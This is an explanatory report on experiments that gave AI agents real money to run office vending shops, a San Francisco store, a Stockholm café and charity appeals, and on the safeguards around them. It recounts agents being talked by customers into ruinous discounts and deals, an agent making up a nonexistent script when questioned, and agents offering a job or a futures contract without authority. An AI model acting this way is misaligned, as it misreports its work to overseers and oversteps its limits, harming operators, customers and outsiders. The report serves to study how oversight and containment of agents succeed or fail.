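# Safeguards and failures in experiments that gave AI agents real money: Project Vend, AI Village and their successors

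## What were these experiments, and what did their operators need to contain?

Since early 2025 a few organisations have put AI agents in charge of shops, a café and charity appeals, with real money and real customers. An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that acts over many steps through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. The operator is the organisation that sets up the agent, gives it money and access, and is responsible for what it does. The operators discussed here are Anthropic, which develops Claude; Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents; and Sage, a charity that publishes the website AI Digest and runs a project called AI Village.

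The agents made many mistakes, some costly and many funny. Beforehand, each operator had to decide what the agent could buy, sign or send, and who would check. Those decisions make up containment, which is everything that limits the harm an agent can do, whatever it tries to do.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot click a button or pay a bill itself, so software around the model does that. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the cycle used in Sage's project. The software sends the model a prompt describing its situation and listing the available tools. The model replies in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to a group chat. A server carries out the request, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the cycle repeats.

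The system prompt is the part of the prompt that stays the same throughout, and it gives the model its role, goals and rules. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the one from Anthropic's first shop. It told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

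Memory is harder to arrange. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its "context window", and an agent that runs for weeks produces far more than that, so operators have the agent keep notes. In AI Village, the software encourages an agent to write notes every 40 actions, then starts a fresh session with those notes in the prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them, and some facts get lost. Binksmith mentions agents that drop the fact that they have a Twitter account and never post again. In a business, the same weakness costs money. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' staff, blamed it for a café agent's repeated over-ordering. Once an old order had dropped out of the context window, the agent had no record of it.

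Engineers call the tools, notes, prompts and procedures around a model its scaffolding. Every action the model takes passes through the scaffolding, so an operator can intervene there. The operator picks the tools and writes the system prompt, and can also log everything and make the software wait for a person's approval before it carries out a request.

### The deployments

In the first experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

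Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business with better tools and two additional agents, one acting as chief executive and one making custom merchandise. The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and branches in the company's New York and London offices. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break both versions in their newsroom. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) counted seven such machines by August, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales.

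AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as possible. Binksmith reports in *Introducing the AI Village* that the agents picked Helen Keller International and opened a page on the donation site JustGiving. They had no money of their own at that stage, and Binksmith mentioned access to it only as an idea for later. But they had a computer, an internet connection and email, so they could contact almost anyone. Sage has since changed the goal many times. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year, including a merchandise contest and a live event in a San Francisco park.

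In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from office refrigerators to a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card. According to SFist (2026), Luna was told to open a store for less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders did not expect it to be lucrative. Luna chose the concept, stock and prices for the store, called Andon Market, and hired its staff.

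Andon Café opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Baristas make the coffee, and an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything else. Mona started with a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported that the café was still open but unprofitable, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

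| Deployment | Operator | Start or report | Models | Task | Customers or audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Run an office shop at a profit | Anthropic employees |
| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Reported December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Run office shops in three cities | Anthropic employees; *Wall Street Journal* reporters |
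| AI Village | Sage | April 2025 | 19 models from five developers in 2025, more since | Changing goals, starting with a charity appeal | Donors, viewers, people online |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch | Open and run a store | The public in San Francisco |
| Andon Café | Andon Labs | April 2026 | Google Gemini | Run a café | The public in Stockholm |

### Why the operators used real money

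Andon Labs already had a simulation called Vending-Bench, which tests language models by having an agent run an imaginary vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs.

Anthropic presented its office shop as the logical next step, a way to see how results from the simulation carried over to the physical world. After the second phase, it wrote that simulations "only get you so far" and that the shop had exposed its staff to a range of unexpected situations. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, was more specific in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, saying that simulated safety tests miss how a model behaves under real economic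 and social pressure. Unlike simulated customers, Anthropic's employees would spend an afternoon trying to talk the shop out of its stock for fun. Sage makes a similar argument. Tekofsky writes that standard benchmarks measure narrow skills in controlled settings and don't show what an agent does with a computer, the internet and a vague goal.

Andon Labs also has a commercial aim. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its start-up investor's website, promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety of having people in the loop "a mirage". In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking, according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Yet Andon Labs had promised in its safety report to keep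 a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until models and controls could withstand manipulation. The company therefore has a practical reason to learn what could replace human oversight, which it relies on for now but means to remove.

### Three kinds of loss

The most visible loss is the operator's own money. The office shop sold goods below cost and gave some away, and by September 2026 Andon Market had about $60,000 left of its $100,000. The operator chose this risk and can limit the cash at stake, but rent on a three-year lease is due however much money is left in the account.

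Customers and staff can lose too. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported that a barista in Stockholm described messages from Mona at all hours of the night, forgotten holiday requests and regular requests to pay for purchases himself. These people chose to deal with the business, but that doesn't mean they agreed to bear the consequences of its errors. Andon Labs accepted some of the responsibility. It employs the San Francisco staff itself and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so their livelihoods do not depend on the agent's judgement alone.

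Agents also affect outsiders, the people and organizations that never agreed to take part. In AI Village, agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others, most of which contained invented claims. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, similarly objected that the café's agent took up the time of suppliers and police, and argued that a person should approve what an agent sends out.

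A budget protects only the operator. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an agent with an empty account can still waste a stranger's time. An operator who watches only the balance will miss this harm.

### Four kinds of safeguard

An access restriction withholds an ability, so it works whether or not the person or AI being restricted is honest, careful or bright. For example, a couple going on holiday can stop their house-sitter from driving their car by taking the keys with them. Anthropic did the same in the first phase of Project Vend with an email tool that could not send real email. The weakness of an access restriction is that it also prevents useful actions, such as the house-sitter driving the dog to the vet.

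An instruction is like a note beside the car keys asking the house-sitter not to take the car. It takes almost no effort to write and can cover any number of cases, but the house-sitter has to read it, remember it and comply. AI agents often failed to do this with their own instructions. Andon Labs lists giving discounts among its vending agents' common mistakes, even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

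Human approval sits between the two. The house-sitter may call a plumber, but the plumber will not start until an owner agrees by phone. After a customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend on licensing algorithms, one of Andon Labs' vending agents drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A human reviewer rejected the email before it was sent.

Monitoring with later correction lets an agent act first and leaves mistakes to be fixed afterwards. Andon Labs had other language models read its agents' messages in overlapping sections and report obvious misbehaviour, while its staff followed the Slack conversations. How much this helps depends on whether the action can be undone. The shop can cancel an order before it ships, but it can't take back an email that a stranger has already read.

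In practice operators combine these, and the combination can be weaker than its name suggests. AI Village's agents have working Gmail accounts. Sage tells them to request approval before they contact real people, and if Sage refuses, the agent is prompted not to go ahead. An agent that ignored these instructions could still send the email. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no means of paying suppliers, so a purchase needed a person whatever the agent did. Both operators could truthfully report that a human approves the action, but only Project Vend's arrangement would stop an agent that skipped the request.

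### How far the evidence goes

None of these deployments had a control group. The Washington Times (2026) relays Andon Labs' description of the café as a "controlled experiment", but the company opened one café run by one agent, with no matching café under a human manager. Anthropic changed its shop's model, instructions and tools over the same months, and acknowledged that no clean line separates the two phases. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The shop's finances improved, but nobody can say with confidence how much each change contributed.

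AI Village shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Its agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026, when the models were far more capable. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to reduced human interest, as fewer people followed along and viewers could no longer join the agents' chat. The team calls the project a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to laboratory work. Each model also has only one running copy with one set of memories, so a strange habit may come from the model itself or from something that copy happened to write in its memory.

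Most public information about these experiments comes from their operators. Anthropic tested its own product, and Andon Labs' main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the start-up behind it. The operators have published plenty that embarrasses them, which counts in their favour, but they choose the excerpts, and Andon Labs warns that its examples may leave out parts of a conversation. There are some outside checks. Reporters have visited the store and the café, and Sage has released more than a year of its agents' records to researchers. Kozobarich followed AI Village as an independent observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

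The customers were staff at technology companies, and they tried to trick the vending agents several times a day at every site. Andon Labs concedes that this may make the experiments less realistic. The frequent attempts make the vending machines a hard test of resistance to manipulation, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary shop would face it.

One well-documented failure is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but this kind of evidence rarely shows that a safeguard works. If no failure is recorded, the safeguard may have stopped something or the agent may never have tested it, and an operator's summary seldom makes clear which.

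## How much could the agents spend, and who had to approve it?

Before 2026, hardly any of these agents could pay for anything themselves. The agent chose what to buy, and a person or a payment company handled the payment. How much an operator could lose depended on who could refuse a payment and whether they had any reason to.

### The office shops

In the first phase of Project Vend, a purchase often began with a request on Slack. Claudius searched the web for suppliers, decided whether to stock the item and wrote to a wholesaler. Its email tool could not send real email, so the order went to Andon Labs, which was secretly acting as the wholesaler. According to Claudius's system prompt, Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free. Anthropic published the prompt with placeholders for the hourly fee and the opening balance, so the shop's original budget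 is unknown.

Under this arrangement Claudius could not order from a real company by mistake or commit Anthropic to a contract with one, but the shop could still lose money. Having a person handle every purchase is a weak safeguard if that person's job is only to fill the order. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell at a loss. Andon Labs' staff could have refused that order, but they were playing a wholesaler, and wholesalers do not normally refuse an order because the customer's retail price is too low.

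Payments from customers came in separately, through the iPad or Venmo. Customers relied on Claudius for the Venmo details, so the limits on its email did not protect them when it made up an account.

In the second phase, Claudius had a real web browser and could look up prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. Anthropic still left each purchase to a person, but it added a tool for creating payment links so Claudius could collect a customer's money before ordering. If the customer has already paid a sensible price for a special order, the shop does not lose much even when nobody examines the purchase.

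Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that a person also had to take the final step of placing orders in the company's own network of vending machines. Staff paid refunds by hand too, which kept the money safe but left customers waiting when staff once took a while to respond to their requests. During that delay, the agent acting as chief executive wrote in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in its reasoning and created many useless notes and tasks.

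### Eighty dollars at a time

The *Wall Street Journal* trial is the only one of the vending deployments with a published budget. Joanna Stern, the journalist who ran it, explained the rules in an article that *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025) reproduces. Claudius started with $1,000. In the first version, Stern had to approve each purchase. In the second, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 each on its own. This gave it more freedom than Anthropic described for its own offices, where Claudius asked a person about every purchase.

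A limit per order restricts the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Thirteen orders of $80 come to $1,040, which is more than Claudius had at the start. To contain total spending, the operator also needs a limit per day or for the whole trial. Neither Stern nor Anthropic explains whether software would have refused an order above $80 or whether the prompt merely told Claudius not to place one.

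The purchases that made the trial famous came in the first version, when every order needed approval. Claudius bought a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and several bottles of wine. All of them arrived, and Claudius gave them away. By then, Stern writes, it was more than $1,000 in the red. Stern could have stopped these orders, but a journalist who wants to find out how far a shopkeeping agent will go has little reason to do so.

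A stricter approver might also have allowed the PlayStation purchase. A shop can resell a games console at a profit, and the newspaper was able to return this one. The loss came from the price, which Claudius could set to zero without asking anyone. Only purchases needed approval, so even a careful check of each order would have missed what the shop charged.

### A rule in the prompt and a limit at the bank

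The system prompt warned Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, but the warning did not block any payments. It could prevent overspending only if Claudius knew its balance, added up its commitments correctly and gave the warning more weight than a customer's request for an item such as a tungsten cube.

Claudius was poorly placed to track its balance, because it kept the balance and expected cash flow in its own notes and was prone to inventing details. The bankruptcy rule also had little effect at the newsroom shop. It probably applied there, since the instructions Stern quotes match the wording of the office prompt. The shop started with $1,000 and ended up more than $1,000 in the red, which put it below zero, but the experiment continued and Anthropic supplied a newer version of the agent.

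A limit set at a bank or card company applies regardless of what the agent believes. When a shop submits a card payment, the company that issued the card checks it against the cardholder's limit and approves or declines it. If a customer convinces an agent that the board has tripled its budget, the issuer will still decline any payment above the actual limit.

Card companies now sell this kind of limit specifically for AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* describes one from Mercury, a financial services company for businesses. A person creates a virtual card and chooses its budget, permitted merchants and spending categories. Mercury automatically declines anything else, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Fortune (2026) describes a consumer version from the brokerage Robinhood, which gives the agent a separate card number that the customer can delete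 at any time. The customer can also set a monthly cap or ask to be notified when the agent makes a purchase above a certain amount. A notification is much weaker than a cap because someone has to read it in time to act.

These limits are crude access restrictions. A card company can tell that a $70 candle order is within budget, but not that the shop already has too many candles.

### Donations the agents did not hold

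The arrangement for AI Village's charity appeals was even simpler. The agents advertised a fundraising page, donors paid through the platform that hosted it, and the money went to the charity. In 2025, the agents had two JustGiving pages, one for Helen Keller International and one for the Malaria Consortium. *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* names the charity as the beneficiary and explains that the agents opened this second page because some supporters in the European Union could not donate to the first. The agents' appeal on a forum about effective giving, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, directed readers to both pages.

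In 2026 the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, mainly through a similar platform, Every.org. They tracked the total using data that anyone could see. In AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, the agents reported $205 from five supporters on Every.org and nothing on the charity's own donation system, and linked to the data behind both figures.

A mistake from that campaign also suggests that the agents could not see the accounts. According to AI Digest, they believed for weeks that the previous year's appeal had raised $232, the amount shown on one of its pages, until a member of Sage's staff told them the total was $1,984.

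No account of either appeal describes the agents withdrawing money or being able to. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the agents could create and promote a fundraising page but not access the donations. This protected donors from an agent that wasted or lost their money, though it would not have protected them from one that advertised the wrong link. Claudius's invented Venmo account shows that an agent can misdirect a payment without holding the money.

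### A store with a card

Luna had far more direct control over spending. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Andon Labs' founders put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. SFist and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describe a corporate credit card instead.

A debit card draws on money already in the account, so payments normally stop when the account is empty, even if the agent has lost count. A credit card lets its holder borrow up to a limit set by the issuer. If that limit was higher than $100,000, only Luna's obedience would have kept it from borrowing more than its budget. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" subject to a cap, but that description doesn't specify who enforces the cap.

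Luna was not quite fully autonomous, since Andon Labs' staff opened the bank account and still approved significant purchases. The founders have not given a figure for "significant". In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, and made deals to sell local artists' work, without anyone's prior approval. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that one member of Andon Labs' staff approved certain things and that decisions on large capital spending went to a "board" at the company.

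Luna said that small orders went straight through and large ones waited for a person to approve them, which fits what the founders have said. Luna's statements are not reliable on their own. Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'* recounts how Luna explained to a reporter why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to admit that the store sold no tea.

Luna also told Sherwood News that the same staff member had criticised it for being too cautious and told it not to defer every decision. Any approval step is predictably subject to this pressure, because each request takes somebody's time and an operator that wants to test an autonomous business has a reason to discourage requests. Luna said the staff member had also questioned a repeat order for bottled water on another occasion. Luna cancelled the order and offered customers tap water. The cost of a standing order can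 add up until someone questions it, because each delivery may be too small for anyone to notice.

| Deployment | Money available | Who completed a purchase | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Not published | Andon Labs, posing as the wholesaler | No real email; a bankruptcy rule in the prompt |
| Project Vend, phase two | Not published | A person, at the agent's request | No payment interface |
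| *Wall Street Journal*, first version | $1,000 | A person approved each order | Approval of purchases, but not of prices |
| *Wall Street Journal*, second version | $1,000 | The agent, for small orders | $80 per order |
| AI Village charity appeals | None | Donors paid through a donation platform | No apparent access to the gifts |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | The agent, by card; staff approved significant purchases | A cap of $100,000 |
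| Andon Café | About $21,000 | The agent arranged orders and contracts | The starting budget |

### Why a cap on spending does not cap debts

The founders signed the lease on Andon Market themselves. The rent is $7,500 a month for three years, so the full commitment is:

$7,500 × 36 months = $270,000

At $7,500 a month, rent for the 36-month lease comes to $270,000, which is 2.7 times the $100,000 that Luna received. If Luna had bought no stock and hired nobody, its budget would have covered 13 months of rent, leaving $172,500 due for the other 23. Closing early might cost less than the remaining rent, because the landlord could find a new tenant or agree to end the lease.

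Suppose an agent could sign such a lease with a card limit of $100,000 as its only restriction. The first 13 payments of $7,500 would go through, and the card issuer would decline the fourteenth. By then the tenant would have owed the whole $270,000 for more than a year, because signing the lease creates the debt and the card issuer only checks payments as they arrive.

It is also unclear which bills the $100,000 was meant to cover. About $60,000 was left in September, and five months of rent would account for $37,500 of the roughly $40,000 that had gone. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, reports that by late April Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold only $2,000 worth. The store also had wages to pay. Either later sales made up much of the difference, or Andon Labs was paying some of the store's costs from another account. In the second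 case, the fall in the balance would understate what the experiment had cost.

Andon Labs secured the premises for the café in Stockholm, but Mona, the agent running it, signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. The price is not public. Every $100 of fixed monthly charges would add $3,600 over the three years, while a contract that charged only for the electricity used would cost very little if the café closed. Whoever approves such a contract needs to know which kind it is. Mona's remaining cash does not show the size of the commitment. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of the budget was left within weeks of the opening, when almost the whole term of the contract remained.

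PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* notes that the café's lease also required a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of Mona's budget of about $21,000, it used more than 60% of the money before the café made its first sale.

An agent can also take on debt when it receives money. One customer who wanted to give away coffee paid Mona $952 for 300 codes, each good for a cup, so the café owed people 300 coffees that it had sold for about $3.17 each. This was an ordinary deal, but one of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed to a ruinous one. During a "Happy Hour" in which it offered everything for $1, it agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It then described the $1,000 to Andon Labs as a major cash injection.

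The agent estimated that the goods it had promised during the Happy Hour, including a Tesla Cybertruck, would cost about $493,345 to supply. The account held about $1,001. A spending cap would not have blocked anything until the shop tried to fulfil those orders, and anyone watching the bank balance would have thought that business was improving. After someone questioned whether the sale was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Members of the public who had paid in good faith might have been less forgiving than the office pranksters were.

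A card limit covers only the cash an agent can spend. To work out how much the agent can lose, an operator also has to add the future payments it can commit to and the goods or refunds it can promise, then subtract whatever can realistically be cancelled or recovered.

### What the approvers checked

The operators have published very little about whether staff who approved purchases asked if the shop could afford the item, if it was legal, who wanted it and what the shop would charge for it. They describe individual orders that people stopped, but do not say how many requests people approved or refused in total.

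The best example of an approval step that worked comes from Andon Labs' vending machines. Someone copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only the user's name, so it had no good way to spot the impersonation. No order went out, because a person still had to make the purchase.

Human approval depends on the person having accurate information. Another of Andon Labs' agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and left the last button for a person to click, but no such script existed. When a founder questioned the agent, it made up a name and a list of inputs for the script. It later promised to share only product links and cart details, and asked a cardholder to order an Apple Watch for $299.

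A person who places that order by hand will see the real product and price on Amazon's page. If they only click "approve" under the agent's own summary, they will see just what the agent has written, which may be as fictional as the script. A confused or dishonest agent can get past this second kind of human approval much more easily.

### Onions and a security guard

Two episodes in the second phase of Project Vend never reached the purchasing step. In the first, a product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem. Seymour Cash, the agent that acted as its chief executive, called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total.

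The agents were about to bet on the price of onions. The engineer would have bought the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would have settled the difference in price. If onions had risen to $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they had fallen to $0.50, the engineer would have owed the shop $60. The most the shop could gain was $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no upper limit because the price could keep rising. Since the shop would not have handled any onions, there would have been no purchase for anyone to approve before the payment was due.

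Another employee pointed out that the deal would break the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that, according to Anthropic, specifically bans such contracts. Cash apologised for the "initial overreach" and cancelled the plan.

The second episode began when an employee reported seeing several people take items from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone, it backed down and said the job would have needed approval anyway from the chief executive, the same agent that had been enthusiastic about onions in the first episode.

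In both cases people stopped the agent before any harm was done, but only by luck. Colleagues happened to be reading Slack, and one of them knew about an obscure law on onions. If the engineer had made the same request late at night, or if everyone in the channel had been too amused to step in, the agents would have made a deal.

The $5 MacBooks were different because every purchase had to go through a person, whether or not anyone had followed the conversation that led to it. That person might not have recognised that an onion contract was illegal, but having to sign off on the terms would have given them an occasion to ask why an office shop needed one.

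An approval step is harder to build for promises than for purchases. An operator can withhold a payment tool or make the software pause whenever the agent uses one. But a contract or job offer can be a few sentences in a chat, and software has to interpret those sentences to flag them for approval. It is simpler to tell everyone who deals with the agent that its promises don't count until a person confirms them. That might well have been enough among colleagues at Anthropic, but a supplier or job applicant who had never seen the notice would have no reason to doubt the offer.

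## Why did the shops give goods away, and what reduced it?

Claudius needed a person to complete its purchases, but it could set prices and grant discounts by itself. Anthropic reports that in the first phase of Project Vend, employees persuaded it over Slack to issue numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

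One employee light-heartedly asked for a small cube of a very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up what the metal cost, so it sold potentially high-margin goods for less than the shop had paid.

Andon Labs' founders told the podcast Latent Space in June 2026 that they had expected the agent to study sales figures and decide which snacks to restock. Instead, unusual special orders over Slack drew most of the interest. Shoppers buying from the shelf could only accept or refuse the price listed on the iPad, but for a special order, the agent had to set a price while chatting with a customer who wanted it to be low.

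Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them questioned this because employees made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. The discount was practically a 25% price cut for the whole shop, and any item with a profit margin below 25% would sell at a loss. After more discussion, Claudius announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

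The announcement did not change the checkout system. To stick to the plan, Claudius would have had to write it down, find it again when the next customer asked for a discount, and then say no. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, so the agent may have forgotten.

Customers could exploit an agent's poor memory, because an agent that cannot check its earlier promises has to trust the customer or risk breaking its word. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told CBS News that a member of his team tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying that it had already committed to a discount.

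### A helpful assistant behind the counter

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude was trained to be an assistant. Developers train chat models to give responses that people find helpful, which for a chatbot usually means doing what the user asks. In a shop, the user is a customer who wants to pay less. After the first phase, Anthropic speculated that this training had made Claudius far too willing to grant requests. After the second, it still suspected that the training caused many of the problems, and compared the models' outlook to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

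Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Latent Space that the company had wanted Claudius to act like an entrepreneur. If a customer asked for an unusual product, an entrepreneur would wait to see whether five other people wanted it, but Claudius ordered it without waiting.

The instruction to make a profit was in the system prompt, but nobody in these conversations argued for it, while customers could reply to the agent directly. Andon Labs found that agents did better when its staff or a well-meaning customer reminded them of the profit goal and asked whether their plans were feasible. This fits Anthropic's explanation, because the reminder gives the agent someone to please who wants the shop to make money. It also suggests that the effect may not last, since the next customer will want something else.

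Eagerness to please does not explain all of Claudius's mistakes. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Ordering it would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, by 45 cents. Some of its prices were unpopular because they were too high. CBS News quotes an employee who had paid $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

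Petersson gave another example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast episode from August 2025. An agent with roughly $1,600 tried to buy five items at about $500 each. When the software reported that the agent could not afford them, the agent bought three, leaving around $100. This looks more like poor judgement about money than kindness.

According to Petersson, Claudius was mostly not fooled by the old trick of claiming that a relative will die unless the model obeys, though it did give free chips to someone who claimed to be poor and to have lost their food stamps. His co-founder Axel Backlund said that it usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, but that a story built up over ten messages or more always convinced it in the end.

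### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

A friendly conversation during Andon Labs' $1 Happy Hour led the shop's agent far from its goal. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing in stock worth buying and asked for store credit to use later. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, treated credit like any other product in the sale and offered $50 of it for $1. Another customer, Ben, then asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000.

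At first the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a good deal for the shop. Ben asked it to do the maths correctly. The agent agreed that it had misunderstood, multiplied $50 by 1,000 and offered $50,000 of credit, calling the deal an incredible investment. A calculator would not have prevented the mistake, because the multiplication was correct.

Store credit is a loan from the customer to the shop, which receives cash now and repays it later in goods. With an ordinary gift card, a customer pays $50 for $50 of goods. The shop borrows without interest and still earns its usual profit when the customer spends the card. In the Happy Hour deal, the shop was to borrow $1,000 and repay $50,000:

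$50,000 − $1,000 = $49,000 in interest, or 4,900% of the loan

The deal looks slightly less bad if we count what the goods cost the shop instead of their normal prices. If the shop paid 70 cents for something it sells for $1, honouring $50,000 of credit would cost it $35,000, for a loss of $34,000. To break even, it would have to buy its stock for 2 cents per dollar of the selling price.

The agent then made the terms even worse. It let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, and took off another $13 for Ben's Happy Hour orders:

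$50,000 − $1,000 − $13 = $48,987

If Ben paid with credit, the shop received no cash and the loan became a gift, even though the agent had talked of a cash injection. The $13 also suggests that the credit could buy goods at Happy Hour prices. In that case, valuing the credit at normal prices understates what the shop promised, because each remaining dollar could buy an item worth far more than $1.

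A customer had also asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. It gave Ben 10 out of 10 for both. Andon Labs thought the agent was far more focused on these scores than on profit. The request had given the agent a second goal, which it had to return to each time it wrote.

### What Anthropic changed

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic switched to newer general models and gave them better information, tools and instructions. It did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping.

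At first, the agent could quote a price without knowing whether it was above or below cost. The updated inventory system always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. The display covers only goods the shop already owns, so it doesn't help with pricing a special order, which has no purchase cost until somebody finds a supplier.

Anthropic prompted Claudius to check the price and delivery time of new products with its research tools before replying to customers. Its quoted prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that help a company's staff avoid common mistakes.

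Suppose an employee asks for a metal cube that costs the shop $60 from a supplier, plus $20 for delivery. Without checking the cost, the agent guesses that $60 is a fair price, then takes off the 25% employee discount and sells the cube for $45, a loss of $35. If it looks up the $80 cost first, it adds $20 of profit and charges $100.

| | Guessed price, 25% discount | Checked price, no discount | Checked price, 25% discount |
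|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | $60 | $100 | $100 |
| Discount | $15 | $0 | $25 |
| Customer pays | $45 | $100 | $75 |
| Cost to the shop | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Result | $35 loss | $20 profit | $5 loss |

The check turns a $35 loss into a $20 profit. A 20% discount on the $100 quote would erase that profit, and a 25% discount would mean selling at a loss. So the agent has to compare the price with the cost again before agreeing to any discount.

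Software could make that last comparison and refuse any sale below cost. Anthropic does not describe such a rule. It wrote of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did this through the prompt, so the agent could skip the check. A strict price floor would also block sales that a shop has good reason to make at a loss, such as selling off sandwiches that are about to expire.

Payment links address a different risk, that a customer orders something strange and never pays for it. They don't stop the shop from selling below cost. If someone pays $45 in advance for the $80 cube, the shop still loses $35. Cancelling also becomes more awkward because the shop has to refund the customer. Still, collecting payment first gives the agent, or the person placing the order, a chance to compare the amount received with the supplier's price.

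Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer relationship management system (CRM) to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. This is the natural defence against the $200 trick. If a customer says that Claudius promised a discount last week, Claudius can look for a record of the promise. But it has to remember to check, and a missing record proves little unless Claudius records every promise it makes.

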